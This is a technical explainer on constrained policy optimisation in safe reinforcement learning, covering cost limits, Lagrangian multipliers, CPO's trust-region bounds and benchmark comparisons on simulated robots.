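# Constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning: cost limits, kernel methods and adversarial robustness

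## What does it mean to write safety as a limit on cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm. For example, a robot should walk fast without falling, and a car should arrive soon without hitting anyone. Much of the field states such a requirement as a limit on an expected cost, then trains the agent to earn as much reward as the limit allows. These methods are usually called constrained policy optimisation. Researchers test them mostly on simulated robots and vehicles, and recently on some real ones. How much protection the limit gives depends first on what it restricts.

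### The decision problem

At each time step t the agent observes a state sₜ (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action aₜ (the torques on its motors). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a reward R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The next state depends only on the present state and action, which makes this a Markov decision process. The agent acts according to a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters. The agent does not know P and can learn about it only from experience.

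The word "kernel" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Many papers call P "the kernel" or, like *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), the "transition kernel". Kernel methods and Gaussian processes use reproducing kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two points are and from which one can build a space of smooth functions. "The true kernel is unknown" usually means that the transition probabilities are unknown, and using the term "transition probabilities" avoids the confusion.

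The standard measure of a policy is its expected discounted return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. There is a more concrete reading, which Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) use in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*: discounting amounts to an episode of random length. If the episode continues after each step with probability γ, the expected plain total equals the discounted one. A discount factor of 0.99 then corresponds to about 100 steps on average.

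Nearly every algorithm also uses three other functions. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under the current policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in that state. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage.

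A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject is the usual reference, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought the framework to neural network policies. Alongside the reward there is a cost function C, with its own expected discounted total J_C(π) and a limit d. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

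A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. There can be several costs, each with its own limit and its own value and advantage functions, which the learner uses to estimate how a change in behaviour would affect the expected cost. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives two common choices of cost: a signal that equals 1 whenever the agent is in an unsafe state, or a continuous function of the distance to the boundary of the unsafe region. A cost can also measure something other than injury. In an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is the energy an electric car uses, and the limit is the energy its battery can supply before the next charging station.

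For a small problem with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best feasible policy exactly. The research problem is the case where the state space is huge and those probabilities are unknown.

Discounting is convenient for reward, but it gives little weight to costs incurred late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than one per cent of a collision at the start, so a policy can meet a discounted limit and still behave badly late in a long episode. For this reason, Paternain and colleagues guarantee safety only up to a chosen time in tasks with no fixed end.

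### Why the cost stands apart from the reward

The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises a single quantity, R − λC, for some fixed weight λ. Any ordinary algorithm then applies, but λ is difficult to choose. When OpenAI announced *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks with separate reward and cost functions, it called reward design "fundamentally hard", in large part because the designer has to pick trade-offs between competing objectives. Paternain and colleagues point out that a designer may want the agent to stay in a safe region with 99% probability, but no simple formula turns 99% into a weight. The right weight also depends on the task reward, and if the weight is too large, the agent stays safe by never attempting the task.

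A limit has units, so "at most one fall in forty episodes" means the same thing on two different robots, whereas a penalty weight of 3 means nothing until one knows the scales of the reward and the cost. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, make this argument for deep learning generally. In one example, the aim is a neural network with at least half its connections removed. A search over penalty weights needed five further training runs to get near the target, while a constrained method can do so with one. They object to using penalties for requirements that nobody is supposed to trade away, but not for soft preferences.

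### A choice between two actions

A very small example shows what the constrained problem asks for. The agent makes one choice per episode. The safe action earns 0.4 at no cost. The risky action earns 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is d = 0.25. If the policy takes the risky action with probability p, then

J = 0.4(1 − p) + p = 0.4 + 0.6p, and J_C = p.

Reward rises with p, and the limit requires p ≤ 0.25. The best policy therefore takes the risky action a quarter of the time and earns 0.55. Always taking the safe action earns only 0.4, and always taking the risky one breaks the limit, so the best policy must be random.

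The policy's average cost also equals the limit exactly, because a lower cost would mean less reward. The same happens in any CMDP whose limit rules out the highest-reward policy. The average here is 0.25 because three in four episodes cost nothing and one in four costs 1. If a cost of 1 represents a crash, this policy satisfies the constraint while crashing on about 250 trips in every thousand.

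The standard way to find such a policy is to turn the limit into a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

and the method looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimises it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". At price λ the risky action is worth 1 − λ and the safe one 0.4, so the agent is indifferent at λ = 0.6. Below that price it always takes the risk; above it, never. The best attainable value of L is 1 − 0.75λ on the first side and 0.4 + 0.25λ on the second. The two lines cross at λ = 0.6, at a height of exactly 0.55, which is the reward of the best feasible policy. The multiplier also gives the value of a looser limit: raising d by 0.1 raises the best reward by 0.06.

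So the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value. Paternain and colleagues prove that this holds broadly, provided the class of policies is rich enough. But solving the penalised problem may not give the right policy. At λ = 0.6, every value of p earns the same penalised reward, including p = 1, which has a cost four times the limit. A fixed weight therefore either leads to a cost of 1 or 0, or does not determine the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example of this defect, in which no linear combination of the rewards induces the desired policy.

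A fixed penalty fails more badly without randomisation. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.25, the Lagrange multiplier at the true solution is about 0.26, but a fixed penalty with that weight puts the minimiser at x = π/2, where sin x = 1. Any weight above 1 puts it at x = 0.

In practice, then, λ moves during training. After each round the algorithm applies

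λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

which raises the price while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Suppose that in the two-action problem the agent always responds with the best action at the current price, and that η = 0.5. Starting from zero, λ goes to 0.375, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5, and from then on it cycles through 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5. The agent takes the risk only when the price stands at 0.5, which is once in every four rounds. The average over rounds is exactly right, while the policy in any single round is either reckless or timid. Real learners change their policies more gradually than this, but the oscillation is a well-known nuisance.

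Experiments confirm that a fixed weight is hard to choose. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated navigation and running tasks, ten times each, which took 2,000 of the study's 2,480 training runs. The best weight varied between tasks and, within a task, between limits. Even the weight they selected for a given limit often missed it. With a limit of 25, the average cost was 4.75 on a task of driving in circles and 28.05 on a task of pushing a box. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar spread for a different kind of agent. The largest tested weight that kept return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two.

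Penalising only the excess over the limit puts d back into the formula. However, according to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constraint-sensitive policy optimisation, smooth penalties of this kind typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and large weights make training noisy and the policy overcautious.

Spoor and colleagues also plotted the best return against the cost limit d. In the two-action problem, this plot is a straight line with slope 0.6. In their circling task, it is steep below a limit of about 20 and nearly flat above, so tightening the limit from 60 to 40 lowers the best return only slightly, while tightening it from 20 to 10 lowers it a great deal. Judging how demanding a safety requirement is therefore requires knowing the shape of this curve as well as d.

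### Four things called safety

A limit on expected cost is only one of the conditions that papers call safety. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations, and four broad notions matter most for what follows. The two-action problem shows how much these four notions differ. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

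| Requirement | Largest p allowed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes at most 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.415 |
| Chance of ever entering an unsafe state at most 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| No violation at any step | 0 | 0.40 |

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish a frequent small harm from a rare large one if their averages are equal. For example, a cost of 1 in a quarter of episodes and a cost of 100 in one episode out of 400 both average 0.25 per episode. A limit on the tail of the cost distribution can separate the two cases. It usually applies to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. A similar constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still classes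 both expected cost and CVaR as "soft" constraints, in contrast to policies that allow no violation.

The third notion concerns the whole trajectory. Paternain and colleagues call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state never leaves the safe set. This is stricter than requiring safety with probability 1 − δ at each step separately, because small risks add up. A limit on expected cost can guarantee this kind of safety. If the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe visits. The probability of at least one unsafe visit cannot exceed that number, so limiting expected cost to δ guarantees (1 − δ)-safety.

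A limit on expected cost also limits the chance of ever being unsafe, but the reverse does not hold, and the cost limit may have to be very strict. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy that enters the unsafe region in 2% of episodes and then stays there for 50 steps has an expected cost of 1, although its chance of ever being unsafe is only 0.02. A designer who uses a cost limit to guarantee 95% safety over 1,000 steps must hold the average chance of being unsafe at any one step to 0.00005. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the two formulations as different problems and directly constrain the probability that the whole trajectory stays safe.

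The last notion requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability one. A related version places the same requirement on the total cost of an episode, and the policy may then need more information than the current state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that can go left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. With a budget of Δ units, it should go left exactly Δ times and then right. A policy based only on the current state cannot take earlier moves into account, so its only feasible choice is to go right at once. Including the remaining budget in the state solves this problem. Wachi and colleagues use the same method to convert a limit on the total into a limit at each step. They also note that requiring certainty usually lowers the reward.

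### Robustness, and when the limit has to hold

"Robust", like "safe", has several meanings. Paternain and colleagues use it for strategies that avoid episodes far worse than the mean, including strategies that optimise the worst case. It can also mean tolerance of error in estimating cost from a finite number of episodes, tolerance of noise or an adversary that makes the agent misread the true state, or tolerance of an environment whose transition probabilities or costs differ from those in training. The two-action policy is fragile in the last three senses because its expected cost equals the limit. An estimate of that cost from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.04, so the true cost may well be 0.29 when the measured cost is 0.25. If a disturbance makes the agent take the risky action in a tenth of the episodes where it would have chosen the safe one, the expected cost rises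 to 0.325. If the risky action costs 1.2 in the real world instead of 1, the expected cost rises to 0.30.

It also matters when the limit has to hold. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a robot working around people should never injure them, even while it explores. If all the training takes place in a simulator, violations there hurt nobody, so only the finished policy has to meet the limit. Lagrangian methods are better suited to simulator training because, as Castellano and colleagues point out, they typically satisfy the constraints only asymptotically and may violate them an unbounded number of times during training.

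Some guarantees do cover the training period, but they are conditional. Mestres and colleagues show that their method, if started from a safe policy, exceeds the cost limit by no more than a margin made up of estimation bias and sampling error. A designer can tighten the limit by that margin in advance. The guarantee weakens with each update. For it to hold with 95% probability over 1,000 updates, the chance of failure at each one must be 0.00005. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, though they acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the theory's assumptions.

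In an earlier attempt to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit, Achiam and colleagues introduced CPO in 2017 and proved a bound on how far a single update can overshoot. Wachi and colleagues nevertheless list it as having no safety guarantee, either during training or after convergence.

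## How does constrained policy optimisation improve a policy while keeping its cost within the limit?

CPO improves a policy in small steps. It runs the current policy, uses the recorded data to pick a nearby policy that should earn more reward within the cost limit, and repeats. Most of the theory behind CPO deals with how to keep the new policy within the limit using data from the old one.

### Why old data mislead

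A change of policy affects cost because the agent acts differently in the states it already visits and also reaches different states. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a second junction only if it turns left at the first. A left turn at the second junction incurs a cost of 1, and a right turn at either junction ends the episode at no cost. The old policy turns left with probability 0.1 at each junction, so its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A new policy that turns left with probability 0.3 at each junction has an expected cost of 0.09.

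An estimate from the old policy's data is lower than the real cost. At the first junction, the new policy turns left in an extra 20% of episodes. Each of those turns has an expected cost of 0.1 under the old policy, which adds 0.02. At the second junction, the new policy also turns left 20 percentage points more often, but the old policy got that far in only a tenth of its episodes, so this adds another 0.02. Adding both to the old policy's cost of 0.01 gives an estimate of 0.05. This is too low because it ignores that the new policy reaches the second junction three times as often. With a limit of 0.05, the new policy would be accepted even though its real cost is nearly twice the limit.

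The error of 0.04 is the square of the change in probability. If the new policy turned left with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3, the error would be 0.01. Estimates from old data are nearly right when the policy changes little, so CPO takes small steps.

Strictly speaking, one can calculate a new policy's cost from the old policy's trajectories alone, although Tangri and Calliess (2026) call this impossible in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. The method is to weight each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce it. This weight is a product of one ratio per step, so over hundreds of steps a few episodes come to dominate the estimate. Achiam and colleagues avoid this weighting and ask how wrong the simpler estimate can be.

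### The bound on the difference between two policies

Let ρ_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted:

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

Let A be the advantage function of the old policy π, and let Ā(s) be the average of A(s,a) over the actions that the new policy π′ takes in state s. An identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 gives the exact difference in return:

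J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ_π′(s) Ā(s).

The advantage of an action is the expected value of R + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the old policy's value function. If we discount these terms and add them up along a path of the new policy, every V cancels except the one at the start, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value.

The identity needs ρ_π′, which nobody knows without running the new policy. The surrogate puts the old policy's ρ_π in its place:

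L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ_π(s) Ā(s).

The figure of 0.05 for the robot is this calculation applied to cost, without discounting. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) used the same surrogate for reward in TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends. They note that at the old policy the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the return, but the gradient alone does not determine how small the step must be.

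To find out, subtract the surrogate from the exact expression. The difference is

1/(1−γ) · Σₛ (ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)) Ā(s).

Write ε for the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state. The sum cannot exceed ε times the total absolute difference between ρ_π′ and ρ_π, so it remains to bound how far apart the two policies' visits can be. This depends on how differently they act. The total variation distance D_TV(s) is half the sum, over actions, of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|. For the robot it is 0.2 at each junction. Whenever the new policy acts differently, the agent may end up on a different path, and with discounting the consequences can last for the equivalent of 1/(1−γ) steps. Achiam and colleagues make this precise with the transition matrices of the two policies and obtain

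Σₛ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · E[D_TV(s)],

where the expectation runs over the states that the old policy visits. The agent therefore has data for it. Together, the two inequalities give

|J(π′) − L(π′)| ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV(s)].

This is the most useful case of the paper's Theorem 1. The full theorem allows any function f of the state in place of the value function V. Choosing the new policy's own value function would make the bound exact, but computing that function for every candidate policy would be far too expensive. With the old policy's V, the lower half of the bound is Corollary 1, which limits how much worse the new policy's reward can be than the surrogate. The upper half, applied to cost, is Corollary 2:

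J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ_π(s) Ā_C(s) + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV(s)],

where Ā_C and ε_C come from the cost advantages.

Corollary 3 replaces the average total variation in the bounds with the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It can do this because Pinsker's inequality states that D_TV is at most √(D_KL/2). Trust-region methods use the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) over the new policy's actions. An average KL divergence of 0.01, for example, keeps the average total variation below about 0.07.

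These bounds improve on earlier work by using the average divergence across states. The bound of Schulman and colleagues uses the largest divergence in any state, which an agent cannot measure when it has not seen all the states. In their practical algorithm, TRPO, they replaced the largest divergence with the average as a heuristic. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, later proved a lower bound on return that uses the average, which gave TRPO a worst-case guarantee. The 2017 paper added the upper bound needed to limit costs.

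Achiam and colleagues call their bounds "tight" only in the sense that the lower bound, the true difference and the upper bound are all zero when π′ = π. When the policies differ, the bounds can be very loose. In the junction example with γ = 0.99, the surrogate's error is still about 0.04, but the bound allows an error of 8.7. The bound is this loose because the proof has to cover an agent whose diverted path matters for 100 steps, whereas the robot's episode ends after two.

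### From the bound to a trust region

The corollaries suggest an algorithm that, at each update, chooses the policy with the best lower bound on reward among those whose upper bound on cost is at most d. If the first policy is feasible and the advantages are exact, the reward never falls and the cost never exceeds the limit. Each update always has a solution, because the old policy satisfies the constraint. The cost bound must be tight at π′ = π to guarantee this, since a gap there could rule out keeping the old policy.

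Learning would be slow if every update had to keep this guarantee, because the updates would have to be very small. For γ = 0.99, the guaranteed gain in reward is proportional to the surrogate's average advantage minus 140 ε √D, where D is the average KL divergence. The average advantage cannot exceed ε, so only a policy with D below about 0.00005 can have a guaranteed gain. The experiments in the 2017 paper used a limit of 0.01, about 200 times as much. Schulman and colleagues had already had the same problem with their own penalty, and replaced it with a fixed limit on the divergence.

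CPO does likewise. At each update it solves

maximise Σₛ ρ_π(s) Ā(s)

subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ_π(s) Ā_C(s) ≤ d, and D ≤ δ.

The policies with D ≤ δ make up the trust region. (This δ has nothing to do with the failure probability in "(1 − δ)-safe".) The first constraint limits the surrogate cost and leaves out the error term that would have made it safe. Adding the largest possible error back gives Proposition 2 of the paper, which holds for any update that solves this problem:

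J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1−γ)².

Proposition 1 is the matching result for reward: one update cannot lower the return by more than the same expression with the reward's ε.

### What the guarantee is worth

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the allowance above the limit is

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400.

If the cost is at most 1 per step, however, no policy can have a discounted total above 1/(1−γ) = 100, so the proposition rules out no policy. The paper's experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which raises the allowance to about 5,600, while the largest possible total is 200 and the cost limits were between 0.1 and 10. With γ = 0.99, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to reduce the allowance to 1.

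A smaller ε_C reduces the allowance, but even ε_C = 0.01 leaves it at 14. ε_C is the largest amount by which the new policy's actions change the expected cost in any one state. It shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, because a policy has no average advantage over itself. The learner also cannot measure ε_C, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited.

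The result is still useful as theory because it proves that the overshoot vanishes as the steps shrink, for any class of policies, including neural networks. It also shows that the overshoot depends on the size of the step, the length of the horizon and the largest change in cost advantage. The horizon matters most, because the allowance grows with its square. Tangri and Calliess, who extend the bound to a limit on the probability of a large total cost, point out that it loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks as well. The overshoot does not build up from one update to the next, because each new problem starts from the current policy's cost and measures the allowance from d. An engineer can therefore reduce δ when costs overshoot, but cannot use the bound to predict the worst cost.

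The proposition also assumes that the algorithm knows the advantages and the current cost exactly. Achiam's 2016 paper shows that when the advantages are estimates, the penalty on divergence in the reward bound grows by an amount proportional to the largest estimation error in each state. Proposition 2 has no such term. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, CPO guarantees "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but at ordinary settings the proof does not establish how near, so evidence that CPO keeps costs close to the limit has to come from experiments.

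### The practical algorithm

Solving the trust-region problem exactly is too expensive for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO solves an approximation. Let x be the change in the network's parameters. The algorithm estimates four things from a batch of data: the gradient g of the reward surrogate, the gradient b of the cost surrogate, the current excess c = J_C(π) − d, which is negative when there is slack, and a matrix H that describes how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with its parameters. The approximate problem is

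maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Reward and cost are linear in x. The divergence is quadratic because the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy. The trust region is therefore an ellipsoid, and the cost limit is a plane that may cut through it.

This problem has a convenient dual, which has one multiplier for each constraint instead of one variable for each parameter. Let λ be the multiplier for the cost limit, as before, and μ the one for the trust region. (The paper writes ν and λ for these.) The solution is

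x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − λb).

The direction is therefore the one that an agent would follow if it maximised reward minus λ times cost, and μ sets the length. With a single cost limit there is a formula for both multipliers. Let q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the limit restricts the step, then

μ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and λ = (r + μc)/s.

If the best unconstrained step satisfies the cost limit, λ is zero. If c is positive and c²/s is greater than 2δ, the plane does not intersect the trust region, so no feasible update exists.

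Unlike the Lagrangian methods, which adjust λ a little after each round, CPO calculates it from scratch at every update.

Inverting H would be far too slow for a large network, so CPO, like TRPO, uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by repeatedly multiplying by H. The paper defines the step limit in two ways that differ by a factor of two, which matters when reimplementing the algorithm. Its main problem limits ½xᵀHx to δ, as above, but its dual and the closed-form solution in its appendix limit xᵀHx to δ. With δ = 0.01 and H equal to the identity matrix, the largest step has length 0.14 under the first convention and 0.10 under the second.

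Suppose the policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2 (so δ = 0.02). The reward gradient is (1, 1) and the cost gradient is (1, 0), so increasing either parameter raises the reward, but only increasing the first raises the cost.

| Current cost | λ | Step | Estimated change in reward | Estimated change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below the limit | 0 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | +0.141 |
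| 0.05 below | 0.74 | (0.05, 0.194) | +0.244 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 above | 1.58 | (−0.1, 0.173) | +0.073 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 above | none | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With plenty of slack, the agent follows the reward gradient to the edge of the circle. With only 0.05 of slack, it can move the first parameter by no more than 0.05, so it uses the rest of the step to move the second by √(0.2² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.194. The reward gain is only about a seventh smaller. When the cost is 0.1 above the limit, the agent uses the same formula to move the first parameter back, and it still gains some reward from the second.

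An excess of 0.3 is different. The most that any step inside the circle can remove is 0.2, so there is no feasible update. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b.

In this example, the recovery step is (−0.2, 0). It leaves an estimated excess of 0.1, and if the gradients stay the same, the next update is the one in the third row. This direction is justified because the only feasible step at an excess of exactly 0.2 is (−0.2, 0), so the update does not jump when the recovery step replaces the ordinary one. Proposition 2 does not cover recovery steps because they begin where its assumption fails.

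Recovery is more complicated when there is more than one limit. Tangri and Calliess limit both the mean cost and a conservative bound on its tail, which depends on the variance. If no step in the trust region can meet the mean limit, their method reduces the mean without constraining the tail. If the mean limit can be met but the tail limit can't, it reduces the tail bound while respecting the mean limit. It increases reward only when both limits can be met.

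The linear and quadratic approximations may be wrong at the proposed point, so CPO finishes with a backtracking line search. It evaluates the surrogates and the divergence at the new parameters, and if they fail the constraints, it shortens the step and tries again. Implementations differ in how strict this check is. The documented version of CPO in OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, allows up to 20 attempts and accepts a divergence of up to 1.5 times the target. If the current policy is within the cost limit, the estimated cost may rise by no more than the slack. The code requires only that the estimated cost does not rise if the policy is already over the limit.

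The line search reuses the old policy's data. It can catch errors in the linear approximation, but not the error in the junction example, where the surrogate itself is wrong. The learner finds out the new policy's true cost only by running it.

**Cost shaping.** Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin Δ to the cost C and apply the limit d to the sum, C⁺ = C + Δ. Because Δ is never negative, a policy that keeps the total of C⁺ below d also keeps the total of C below d. In their experiments, Δ is the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, as predicted by a small neural network trained alongside the policy. The agent therefore incurs a cost before it does anything unsafe, which gives a more informative gradient than the original cost, which was zero almost everywhere. The size of the margin depends on how accurate the network's predictions are, so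 the margin provides no guarantee of its own.

### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks, using three agents of increasing difficulty: a point that moves in the plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid with ten controls. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running round a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the point, the circle is 30 units across and the strip is 5 wide, so it must run a much tighter loop. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The humanoid attempted only Circle.

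| Task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 10 |

The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience. The paper reports its results as learning curves and has no table of final costs.

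The researchers mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, the Lagrangian method in which λ changes gradually. For a fair comparison, they gave both methods the same trust-region steps and line search. They tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for λ and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. They also ran TRPO without any constraint to check that the limits mattered, and it exceeded them in every task.

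CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and in the two point tasks it followed the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but overshot or undershot it during training. It did worst in Ant-Circle, where the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run, at around the 350th update. Running made the old value of λ too low, and the cost rose sharply before λ had increased enough to control it. Starting with a very high λ of 1,000 prevented violations in the point tasks but reduced the reward substantially.

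Fixed penalties did worse. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with a penalty weight of 1 ignored the cost, and agents trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn reward.

The researchers also ran CPO with and without cost shaping on the two ant tasks. The true cost ran slightly over the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the excess. The surrogate's errors in these tasks were therefore small, far below the thousands that Proposition 2 allows, and a modest margin was enough to offset them.

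Some details make the results weaker than they look. In four of the five tasks, the main cost curves show the shaped cost C⁺, which the algorithm constrains, rather than the true cost C. The curves are also averages over several training runs, so individual runs may have gone over the limit even where the average did not. CPO also needed tuning for the ant and the humanoid. The usual estimate of cost advantages had to discount later information more heavily, because otherwise the algorithm greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. All the methods used this setting, but the researchers chose it after seeing such failures.

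In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) reported that CPO without cost shaping exceeded the cost limit in nearly every *Safety Gym* task, even though the surrogate cost stayed within the limit.

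## How do other ways of enforcing a cost limit compare?

CPO's violations in *Safety Gym* were surprising because a simpler method did much better on the same tasks. When OpenAI released the benchmark in November 2019, Ray and colleagues used it to compare CPO with two Lagrangian methods, one built on TRPO and the other on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps updates small by giving no credit for changing an action's probability beyond a set ratio. In the 18 tasks, a point, a car or a four-legged robot called Doggo had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Each method had three training runs per task.

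| Method | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Both columns show values as fractions of those for unconstrained PPO. CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it but kept only a quarter to a third of the return. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned no return, and CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that breaks it, and by that rule the Lagrangian methods win easily.

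The researchers tuned each method by hand and ran CPO without cost shaping, so the study may understate how well CPO can perform. Bias against CPO is unlikely, since Achiam was one of the study's two lead authors. The researchers attribute CPO's results to approximation errors. TRPO-Lagrangian takes the same kind of trust-region step, so the main difference is how each method sets λ. CPO recalculates λ from estimated gradients at each update, so consistent errors in those estimates recur each time. A Lagrangian method keeps raising λ while the measured cost exceeds 25, whatever the cause.

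### Multipliers that react faster

The weakness of the Lagrangian rule is its delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the rule is what engineers call integral control, because λ is proportional to the accumulated excess cost. They add the two other terms of a standard industrial controller, one proportional to the current excess and one to its rate of increase:

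λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ = J_C(π) − d is the current excess, I is the running sum of Δ (kept at or above zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian rule.

The two-action problem shows the effect. The limit is 0.25, and the risky action is worth taking while λ is below 0.6. Suppose the learner learns gradually, so that after each round the probability of the risky action changes by 0.2 × (0.6 − λ), staying between 0 and 1. This probability is also the expected cost. Both versions below start from a safe policy and use K_I = 0.5, and the second adds K_P = 2.

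| Round | Cost, integral only | λ | Cost, with proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 29 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

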